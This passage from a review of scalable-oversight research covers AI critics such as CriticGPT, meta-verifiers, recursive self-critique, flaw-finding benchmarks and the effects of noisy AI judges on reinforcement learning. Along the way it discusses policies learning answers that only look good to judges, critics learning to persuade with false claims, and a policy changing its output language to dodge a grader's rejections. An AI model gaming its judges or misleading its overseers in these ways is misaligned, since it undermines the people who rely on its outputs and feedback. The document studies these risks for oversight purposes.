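An assisted judge learns only about the flaws that the critic describes. To find out how many flaws the critic leaves out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating answers, discriminating between flawed and sound ones, and critiquing them. They put the abilities on a common scale by measuring how well each worked for choosing between two answers by the same model.

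The researchers compare the quality of the answers that three methods pick from a pair. Generation picks one of the two answers at random. Discrimination picks the answer the model scores as less likely to have a flaw. For critique, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person decides whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the method picks the answer with the less serious flaw.

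One of their measures is how often the selected answer beats a random one from the same pair, with a tie counting as half a win. A random choice scores 50%, and a perfect choice scores only 75% because half the time the random answer is the selected answer itself. If discrimination scored 62% and critique 57% (invented numbers), the model's scores would reflect differences in quality that its critiques failed to convey.

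On summaries, discrimination and critique both beat a random choice, but discrimination did better, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. Among the artificial tasks, discrimination did better on logic puzzles, while critique did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Critique's advantage on those two tasks may come from the method, since a checker who knows the truth throws out false critiques and nothing similar corrects the model's own scores. A human also checked the critiques of summaries, which makes it more striking that they still fell behind.

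The gap matters for training. If the critic cannot explain what is wrong with a model's worse answers, an assisted judge will reward some of them, even when the model can write some good ones. Saunders and colleagues expect training to then produce answers that look good to people but aren't. If a model could always explain the flaws it detects, people would have a much better chance of noticing when it misleads them.

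The gap could also have a more innocent cause. Some contractors wrote weaker summaries than others, and a model might recognise their style. It could then correctly predict that a summary has flaws without detecting any particular one, so it would have nothing to put in a critique.

Later in 2022, Leike called the measured gap surprisingly small and wrote that the team had struggled to find a clean example of the problem in toy tasks or in code. McAleese and colleagues returned to the problem with classifiers that predicted whether a program contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. At least in code, then, a model can describe flaws that a classifier misses, so comparing a critic with a classifier may understate how much the critic leaves out.

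Saunders and colleagues also ran a test without human judges. They used pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and compared how well different model scores picked the honest one. The model's direct estimate of whether a summary had a flaw always did better than its rating of its own best critique, however many critiques it chose from. On this task, a developer who wanted labels would have done better to use the direct estimate than the critiques.

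Critiques can have an advantage where human labels are wrong. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered. People would label the affected programs as safe, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the hole, and a person who had never thought of it could then confirm it.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

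Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the method to more realistic work. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, with RLHF, whereas the earlier critics had only been trained to imitate people. CriticGPT reviewed answers to real ChatGPT requests, and those answers were mostly Python code.

For most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They were supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the program they had altered, and these rankings were used to train CriticGPT's reward model.

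The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model with suitable instructions both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors (the paper plots the shares without stating them). Raters, who didn't know who wrote each critique, preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

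McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They think some people could outperform the models, though probably not the people doing this work for OpenAI.

Planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so the researchers also used bugs that ChatGPT had produced and a contractor had already caught. These were easier for people to spot and generally less severe. On these bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in also 63%. The smaller lead over people makes sense, since a person had already found every bug in this set.

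CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave ratings that low to only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

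The comparison somewhat overstates the value of the critiques. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were presumably worse than average, and some reviewers may have accepted its criticism without checking. Still, a critic that leads reviewers to a serious problem in about one in four flagged answers would be a good way to choose which answers to reread.

### Invented bugs and the search setting

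CriticGPT's critiques contained many more invented bugs and nitpicks than the contractors'. Training had made both less common than in ChatGPT's critiques, but McAleese and colleagues still describe the rate as quite high. They found that critics which invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. A critique with ten comments is more likely to mention the real bug than one with two, but it is also more likely to include something false.

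Their response was a search procedure that lets developers choose the balance without retraining the critic. The program forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage from the answer, which commits it to commenting on that passage. It generates four such critiques and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic quote another passage and continue, with four versions of each. After four rounds it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

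reward-model score + w × number of quoted passages.

The developer sets w, the bonus added to a critique's score for each passage it comments on. Suppose one critique comments on two passages and scores 1.0 before the bonus, while another comments on five and scores 0.4. With w at 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With w at 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, 1.9 to 1.6. Raising w produces longer, more complete critiques that also contain more false claims.

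McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of human labels and train a policy for each setting, which they considered too expensive. The answer presumably depends on the judge, since a careful reviewer with an hour to spare can use a long list of comments, while a hurried one may do better with two that are probably true.

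### People and CriticGPT together

The strongest evidence for showing critiques to a judge comes from contractors who worked with CriticGPT. Each review started with CriticGPT's comments in it, and the contractors could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added new ones.

The resulting critiques were far more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own critiques but contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. The researchers could not get as good a combination from the model alone by changing the search setting. The contractors were evidently removing false comments without losing many true ones, as one would expect from the argument for advisory critiques.

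Contractors who worked with model critiques didn't remove all the false claims, and contractors working alone made the fewest. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a bug the model had invented. Separate experiments are needed to measure how often judges check a critique and how often they defer to it.

OpenAI also claims in its announcement that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is how often raters comparing two critiques of the same program preferred the assisted contractor's to the unaided one's. It therefore measures how good other contractors thought the critiques were, not how often a judge reached the right verdict. By the same measure, CriticGPT alone did at least as well, at 63%.

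### Could a critic learn to persuade?

Rewarding a critic according to people's rankings, as in CriticGPT's training, may teach it new ways to please the rankers, much as the policy in experiments by Wen and colleagues learned to argue with fabricated evidence. The judge would then see critiques that training had selected for being convincing. Critics trained by imitation largely avoided this risk, and Saunders and colleagues thought their models were unlikely to produce critiques that no contractor would have written.

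McAleese and colleagues note that style affects which critique people prefer, and that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims or may not notice when a critique leaves out something important. These are the main parts of the problem of persuasion, though the paper doesn't describe them that way.

The researchers had contractors plant bugs in programs to make critiques easier to judge. A contractor who has just planted a bug knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention, and can easily mark down a fluent critique that misses it. Contractors agreed with one another much more often about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about its other qualities. They also agreed more about which critique was better overall when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, although the researchers measured this using GPT-4 rather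 than people as the evaluator.

Knowing about the planted bug helps contractors catch critiques that leave it out, but it helps less with critiques that add something false. A contractor who knows about one bug still may not know whether the other four comments in a critique are true. Because the reward depended on the overall ranking, a convincing false comment next to a correct description of the planted bug could still have earned a high reward. Contractors did report fewer invented bugs from CriticGPT than from ChatGPT, which suggests that training hadn't made the problem worse. But they were the people a persuasive critic would have fooled, so their reports aren't conclusive.

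Training on planted bugs can also narrow the range of errors a critic reports. Before the researchers added the search procedure, CriticGPT learned to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the planted ones, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. Planting bugs also requires people who understand the work well enough to damage it in a way they can explain. Programmers can do that with a short Python function, but it would be much harder with a research plan that nobody fully understands.

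### Verdicts on hard programs, and later work

The critiques are supposed to improve verdicts, but McAleese and colleagues tested this directly in only one setting. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-competition problems, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. They saw one AI critique of each solution, from an early critic about the size of GPT-4. The critiques didn't significantly help them pick the correct solution.

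The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation. They had generated many solutions to each problem to find suitable pairs, whereas the critic had a single attempt at each one and couldn't find the bugs. If so, the first assumption failed in these experiments, and they show that a judge gets little from a critic that cannot find the flaw. Current models are far better at finding bugs than that critic was, but they also write harder programs, so better critics alone don't make the result irrelevant.

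Neither Saunders and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues tested the last step of the argument, which would require training one policy on the verdicts of assisted judges and another on those of unaided judges, then comparing the two policies. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but say it was too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, but admit this could be wrong if critics add consistent biases of their own to the labels.

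OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its labelling process. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as a useful influence that was unsuitable for deployment. The paper's newer reviewer, which engineers use in production, can search the whole codebase and run programs. Giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, whereas CriticGPT's search method could only trade one off against the other.

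Trębacz and colleagues also found some support for the idea that checking takes less work than writing. Their reviewer recovered a large share of known serious issues with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But when they gave it less computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test covered only issues that people had confirmed, so it couldn't measure how many the reviewer and the people had both missed.

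They concluded that the two uses of AI checking need different models. Their automated checks during training are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that causes false alarms. A reviewer that advises people has to be right more often when it reports a mistake, even if it misses more of them, because engineers stop reading reviews that waste their time.

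## The case for checking a critique before it counts

A developer can also use a critique to train the policy only if it passes a test. The test might check whether the critique led to a correct answer, or whether the flaw it reports exists. The critic can then make many mistakes without doing much damage, and nobody has to read every critique. The difficult part is finding a test that is more reliable than the critic.

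### Weak critics and a stronger model

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, apply such a test to critics weaker than the policy. They argue that a model that can't solve a problem, or tell a right solution from a wrong one, may still give useful advice, such as that the solution never uses a stated condition or that a boundary case needs checking. The stronger model can then use its own knowledge to correct the solution, so a vague critique is good enough as long as it doesn't mislead.

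The researchers first tried this without training the strong model. The strong model answered a question, the weak model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it given the critique. In the main experiments, the strong model was Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion. They were tested on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The researchers repeated the process up to 16 times per question and counted the question as solved if any of the final answers was correct.

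A further experiment tested whether the quality of a critique matters by giving the strong model one selected critique per question, alongside each of its first answers. Where such critiques existed, the "best" was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| Solved within 16 attempts | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
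| Strong model alone | 83.84% | 77.82% |
| Revised, each answer with its own critique | 90.40% | 90.76% |
| Revised with the best critique | 92.42% | 90.94% |
| Revised with a random critique | 87.37% | 88.54% |
| Revised with the worst critique | 83.33% | 87.99% |

On GPQA Diamond, the content of the critique clearly matters. When a question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct, the best critiques beat the worst by nine points, and the worst left the strong model no better off than it was alone. But this scoring favours anything that makes the answers more varied, and random guessing among the four options would solve 99% of the questions. With a single attempt, critiques raised the score only from 50.51% to 51.99%.

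The gain on IFEval is large even with a single attempt, from 61.61% to 72.11%. It is less clear whether the critiques caused the gain, because the experiment has no condition in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. The model might notice a missed word count just by rereading the instructions. The lack of this condition is a serious gap because Bai and colleagues had found that their larger models revised about as well without a critique.

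The worst critiques add to the doubt, since the gain with them was still 10 points, compared with 13 for ordinary critiques. But they may not have been very bad, because many questions probably had no critique that had turned a right answer wrong, and for those the strong model would have received an ordinary one.

The comparison also favours revision because each revised answer takes two attempts by the strong model, so eight revised answers take as many attempts as 16 unrevised ones. When the number of attempts is equal, revised answers still score higher on GPQA Diamond (86.36% to 83.84%) and IFEval (88.05% to 77.82%), but slightly lower on 60 competition maths problems tested with a different pair of models (85.00% to 86.67%). A weak critic probably helps a stronger model on hard science questions, but these figures don't show how much it helps with following instructions.

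### Training on the critiques that pass

Jin and colleagues then used critiques to train the strong model. In each pass through the training questions, the current model writes eight answers to every question, the weak model critiques each one, and the strong model revises. A critique enters the training set only if

h = r_out × r_rub

equals 1. The first factor, r_out, is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second, r_rub, is 1 if the critique is relevant and useful as guidance for a revision. Without this second factor, a critique could get through because the strong model ignored it and corrected the answer unaided.

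The model then learns to answer as it would have with the critique in view. At each word of the original answer, the researchers compare the model's probabilities for the next word without the critique, p, with its probabilities when the critique is part of the input, q. The penalty for that word is

Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

summed over the possible next words v. Suppose the model gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "unless" 0.3, but with the critique in view it gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The penalty is 0.18, and training reduces it by moving the first pair of probabilities towards the second. After enough of this, the model should no longer need the critique. The revised answer serves only to test the critique, and the model never trains on its text.

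On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.60% to 68.69% by the end of training, about two-thirds of the gain from showing it critiques directly. The science experiment, which used smaller models, 129 training questions and 121 test questions, went less well. Average accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after the sixth of ten passes but fell to 39.26% after the last. The peak may be mostly luck, because there were so few questions and ten checkpoints to choose from.

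The filter also has a gap because it doesn't require the first answer to be wrong. If the critic invents a flaw in a correct answer and the strong model changes nothing, the revision is still correct and r_out is 1. Only the relevance check can then reject the critique, and that check requires judging critiques, which is the problem the filter was supposed to solve.

A more basic objection is that computing r_out requires the correct answer. A developer who has an answer key can reward correct answers directly and may not need a critic at all. Critiques could still help, since they give guidance at every word, while an answer key gives one number for the whole answer. But the training results only compare the model with itself before training, so they don't show whether critiques did better than the key alone would have. And the paper recommends weak critics for work the supervisor cannot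 judge, where nobody can compute r_out.

Both training experiments tested the model on the same kind of task it had trained on, so they did not test whether training this way on questions with known answers also helps on questions without them. It plausibly may, since advice such as "check the boundary case" applies widely.

### Checking whether the flaw exists

A reader can often confirm that a step in a mathematical proof fails without knowing how to repair it, so they can check a critique of the proof without an answer key.

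*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a proof, list its flaws and give it a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

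This reward depends only on the score. If an expert and the verifier both give a proof 0, the verifier gets full reward even when the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The filter behind Meta's Critic-RM had the same weakness.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's written analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier assesses whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. They multiply the verifier's reward by this rating, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a verifier that gives the correct score but invents a flaw can now receive no reward.

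The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation. The true improvement may be smaller, because the verifier had just trained on the meta-verifier's feedback. The accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same, so by this measure it was no better as a source of labels. Its reasons had improved, though, which matters when people have to act on them or a policy model uses them to repair its proof.

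The researchers also made the policy critique its own proofs. The policy's reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-critique. The self-critique earns its share only if the score it gives the proof is close to the verifier's and its analysis is sound. If the proof scores zero, the policy still earns 0.24 for describing the faults accurately, but nothing if it declares the proof correct.

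With a large amount of computation, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 undergraduate Putnam competition. Human experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the system's own grading. They show that the whole procedure works on competition problems, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed.

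### Critiques of critiques

A meta-verifier's assessment is also a critique, so another reader could check it too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each further level of critique is easier than the one below. A critique of a proof already identifies the steps that matter, so someone checking it can concentrate on those.

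The researchers tested this on 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. The participants answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, in five tests of 64 questions each. At the first level, a participant saw two other people's answers with their working, compared them, and gave their own answer. The researchers call this comparison a critique, although it does more than look for flaws. At the second level, a participant saw two answers and two critiques of them, and again gave an answer.

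On high-school maths, accuracy rose from 66% for people working alone to 83% at the first level, 91% at the second and 94% at the third. On an English reading test, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67%. The higher levels mostly took no longer than answering from scratch, even though people had more to read.

People at the higher levels also benefit from more people's work. A second-level answer relies on two answers and two critiques, so the researchers compared it with a majority vote among five people who each answered alone. The second-level participants did better on all five tests, though only by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points, or about one to six questions per test.

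The results were less consistent when people oversaw AI, which is the proposal's intended use. The researchers chose maths and English questions on which two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did better than the participants. The models wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of those critiques, and the participants gave the final answer.

| Human accuracy after reading | Maths, 7B model | Maths, 72B model | English, 7B model | English, 72B model |
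|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 44% | 44% | 34% | 34% |
| Two answers | 53% | 69% | 59% | 67% |
| Answers and critiques | 56% | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques | 55% | 66% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. After that, accuracy went up and down, and in three of the four columns it was lower at the last level than at the one before. People usually did better than the model output they had just read, by up to 8.6 points, but twice they did slightly worse. These results give some evidence that people can improve on the work of a model that outperforms them, but little evidence that three levels are better than one.

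Wen, Lou and colleagues also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This makes differences between levels easier to see, but it removes the cases where every answer and critique is most likely to contain the same mistake, which are the cases where an overseer would most need help.

In an experiment with models at every level, extra levels didn't help Qwen2.5 14B or Google's Gemma 2 9B recover from a shared mistake. When Qwen2.5 received two wrong answers, it produced the right one as a critic only 1.1% of the time. Gemma 2 did so 13.6% of the time as a critic, but only 2.7% at the third level. Even with one right answer and one wrong one, Qwen2.5 ended up with the right answer only 55.5% of the time. These are small models from 2024, and current ones would surely do better.

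### Where the checking stops

If every critique needs a check and every check is another critique, the checking never ends. In practice, developers stop at something they trust for other reasons. Jin and colleagues stop at an answer key, while Shao and colleagues stop at experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses, which they used to train the meta-verifier. In formal mathematics, the last check can be a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules, although someone first has to write the proof in the program's language.

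A research plan or a medical opinion has no such end point. A developer could stop when another level of critique changes few verdicts. This would save money, but critics with the same blind spot also agree with one another, so the verdicts could still be wrong.

One level of checking may be enough if the checker is good. In the first section's invented example of 100 answers, a judge who was right about nine flags in ten cut the total errors by half. A second judge reviewing the first would have had at most 3.8 wrong decisions to correct, and would have made some mistakes of their own. The six flawed answers the critic missed would have remained. It therefore seems better to measure the first checker and look for missed flaws than to add more levels.

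### Testing critics on known errors

To measure a critic or a checker, developers need answers in which experts have marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of such answers, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. For one collection, experts, most with PhDs, took faulty GPT-4 solutions to GPQA Diamond questions and revised most of them so that the errors might deceive a non-expert with time to search the internet.

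When researchers know the error in a solution, they can test both whether a model rejects the solution and whether it names the right flaw. The results of these two tests differ greatly on the science questions.

| Model | Flawed solutions it calls flawed | Flawed solutions where it names the recorded error | Sound solutions it calls flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
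| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

o3-mini named the recorded error in fewer than two-thirds of the flawed solutions and rejected almost half of the correct ones. A developer who looked only at the first column would still have thought it an excellent critic. If the developer had then used its judgments as training labels, the correct solutions it rejected would have received no reward.

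Some of the gap between the first two columns exists because the task is hard. A model given both the correct and the flawed solution agreed with the experts about the first error only 74% of the time. A critic that scores 65% may therefore be closer to the practical limit than it seems.

The programming collection tests a meta-verifier's job. GPT-4 had written arguments for and against the correctness of 648 programs. Expert annotators found problems in 323 of the arguments with the right conclusion, or half of them. Recchia and colleagues then asked models and people to explain what was wrong with flawed arguments. When the conclusion was also wrong, o3-mini and the human annotators each identified the recorded problem about 60% of the time. When only the reasoning was faulty, o3-mini identified it 23.6% of the time, the highest rate among the five models, and the annotators identified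 it 26.4% of the time.

The low human score suggests that experts often disagree about what the main problem is. But it also means that a critique with a correct verdict and bad reasons is hard for anyone to catch. Such critiques pass a test based on outcomes, so a meta-verifier is worth using only if it does well on them. The DeepSeek result is more encouraging, though it came from a model that was trained for the task and also graded the improvement.

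Error collections have limits. Experts or models planted many of the errors, and real errors may look different. A Claude model decided whether each explanation matched the experts', and its judgments may have been biased towards some styles of explanation. The experts could also be wrong. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of two clinicians chose the official answer, though they reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so testing newer critics will require newer, harder collections.

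Even so, a developer could require a critic to pass such a test in each subject before using its critiques there. A good result in one subject is weak evidence of a good result in another. In medicine, o3-mini named the recorded error in 66% of flawed answers, while a clinician named it in 34%. In Lojban, a human expert named 87% of the errors, far more than any model did.

### Different checks for different questions

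AI labels show the same unevenness. In *HRLAIF*, a study for Tencent, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of answers. The model reasoned in writing before it scored each answer, and it saw every pair in both orders. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | AI labels that people agreed with | After a check against known answers |
|---|---|---|
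| Open questions | 78% | no check |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Reasoning, reading and summaries | 57% | no check |

These figures exclude ties, so random guessing would score about 50%. On multiple-choice questions the AI labels were no better than chance, mainly because GPT-3.5 favoured detailed and attractive answers over correct ones. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and current models are far better at mathematics, so the exact percentages now matter less than the differences between kinds of prompt. Reporting only the overall agreement rate of 59% would have hidden those differences.

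Li and colleagues trained one policy on these labels and had about 20 people evaluate it on 240 prompts. The evaluators preferred its answers to the starting model's in 58% of comparisons. But they considered 58.3% of its answers satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and useful, compared with 62.9% of the starting model's. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the starting model supplied it, while the trained policy recited much more of the poem and added an inaccurate commentary.

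To remedy this, the researchers used different checks for different kinds of prompts. For mathematics and multiple choice, GPT-3.5 first compared each answer with the known one. Any correct answer ranked above any incorrect one, and GPT-3.5 compared the reasoning only among correct answers. Pairs of incorrect answers counted as ties and had no effect on the reward model. The researchers switched to a stronger judge, GPT-4, to decide whether answers to dangerous prompts were harmful. Human checkers found that GPT-4 was right about 88% of the time. The researchers kept the original labels for the other kinds of prompts.

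A policy trained on the mixed labels gave satisfactory answers to 65.0% of the 240 prompts, 16 more than the policy trained on plain AI labels. Its largest gain was on multiple choice. On mathematics, all three models gave satisfactory answers only 25% of the time, so better labels don't guarantee a better policy. The remedy also doesn't cover the last row of the table, where AI labels were weak and the researchers had no simple way to check them.

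A developer can also judge cases individually and send only the uncertain ones to people, whereas sorting prompts by kind treats every mathematics question alike. Shao and colleagues did this when they needed scores for new proofs. Their verifier analyses each proof many times. When an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times, and the analysis is confirmed if most of the assessments support it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the proof gets full marks. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

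In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that in quality checks the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figure. Discarding the unclear proofs also has a drawback, because they may be the ones the verifier could learn most from.

The cost depends mostly on the share of cases that go to people. Li and colleagues spent about 0.35 yuan to label a prompt with nine answers using their mixed method, and estimated that human labelling would cost about 150 yuan. If one prompt in ten went to people after the AI had labelled it, the average cost would be about 15 yuan per prompt, a tenth of the price of having people label everything. Nearly all of that would pay for the human work.

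The savings are worth having only if the AI is uncertain when it is wrong. Its confidence can be a poor guide. Bai and colleagues, for example, found that written reasoning pushed their feedback model's probabilities close to 1. Disagreement between repeated analyses is probably a better guide, but it can also fail. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 analyses will all miss it less than 3% of the time. But if the verifier cannot recognise that kind of flaw, all 16 will miss it, and the proof will get full marks without an expert seeing it. Developers who send uncertain cases to people therefore also need to send a random sample of the cases that looked certain.

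## Do errors in AI labels average out or spread?

Defenders of AI labels expect a judge's random mistakes to cancel out over thousands of labels, while critics expect a policy to learn any pattern the mistakes share.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic, or patterned, ones. Random errors are equally likely on all correct answers and equally likely on all wrong ones, though the two rates may differ. Systematic errors depend on a property of the question or answer, such as its topic or language. If one correct answer in ten is in French, a judge that rejects all the correct French answers makes systematic errors, though it rejects about as many correct answers as a judge that rejects one in ten at random.

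### Scattered errors

Suppose a judge accepts a share a of the wrong answers and rejects a share b of the right ones, at random. Right answers then earn an average reward of 1 − b and wrong answers earn a, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − a − b.

The gap, J, is 1 for a perfect judge. The critic in the first section's invented example missed 20% of flawed answers and flagged 20% of sound ones, so its J is 0.6. Training on its labels still pushes the policy in the right direction, but less strongly. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing from the labels, and if J is negative, training pushes it toward wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, reports that experiments on code generation agreed with this, although wrongly accepted answers did more harm than wrongly rejected ones at the same J.

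Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs while corrupting some of the rewards. At the error rates they tested up to 20%, its average result was within one percentage point of the result with clean rewards, and at 30% it was within about two points, though their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The policy's score on a maths test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so the formula does not guarantee that training will succeed.

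A developer who knows the error rates can undo random errors on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by subtracting a, the share of wrong answers accepted, from each reward and dividing by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With both error rates at 20%, an accepted answer earns 1.33 and a rejected one −0.33. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

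That only works if the errors are random. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct answers in the answer key with a model's wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Another correction that Cai and colleagues propose failed on these labels, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

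When a judge's wrong acceptances follow a pattern, a policy may also learn to seek them out. Wrong rejections that follow a pattern looked fairly harmless in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. When they rejected every arithmetic answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it would have otherwise. The model avoided the rejections by changing how it wrote, which would not have worked if the judge had rejected answers because of the question's topic.

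### What two models learned from strict judges

Yue and Vance studied that situation with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the policies. For each trivia question, a policy could give a short answer or say "I don't know". It earned 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering scored better on average only if the grader was more likely than not to accept. A standard run trained on 750 questions and tested on about 750 new ones, and the researchers completed 814 runs. Their graders included an answer key and five open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters. The models judged each answer without seeing the correct one.

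The researchers set a threshold for how sure a judge had to be before it accepted an answer. With a probability threshold of 0.5, the judges rewarded many wrong answers and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore also used higher thresholds, at which a judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

Such a strict judge has to reject good answers. On PopQA, one of the three question sets, 83% of Llama's answers were right before training. A judge that accepts 35% of those answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83), even if every answer it accepts is right. Its accuracy and biases affect which answers it rejects, but not this minimum.

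Some of the judges' mistakes didn't spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges would have. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The researchers also built a grader whose mistakes had no pattern, which rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% on new ones, as chance would predict. This is good news for defenders of AI labels, although the mistakes didn't cancel out, and the policy memorised them question by question.

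Training with graders that had the knowledge to judge single answers correctly also helped little, as the policy got only about one more new question in a hundred right. A developer who pays for a more knowledgeable judge therefore has little reason to expect the policy to gain that knowledge, at least in this kind of training.

Judgments about a kind of question did carry over to new questions of that kind. The 750 PopQA training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the strictest version of the Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected 11 of those 12. The researchers then tested Llama on former states that had not appeared in training. Before training, it had named the correct capital for 187 of these states, and afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187. It had given Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all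 32 attempts, but after training it declined to answer. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries.

When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. It had also come to treat former and present-day states more differently than its judges did. One judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama policy trained with OLMo refused 89% of the questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day ones.

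A likely reason is that the policy answers a new question without the judge, using only its own confidence and whatever it can recognise in the question. A reward for one particular wrong answer doesn't help it there, but a feature such as "this is about a country that no longer exists" applies to every question of that kind. Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers concentrated false rejections on eight kinds of question, 87% of the effect carried over to new questions of those kinds, compared with 3% when they placed the false rejections on a random half of the questions of every kind.

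### Twelve verdicts

To check that the former-state verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied the rejections of another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo, onto the training questions. They then changed only its verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states.

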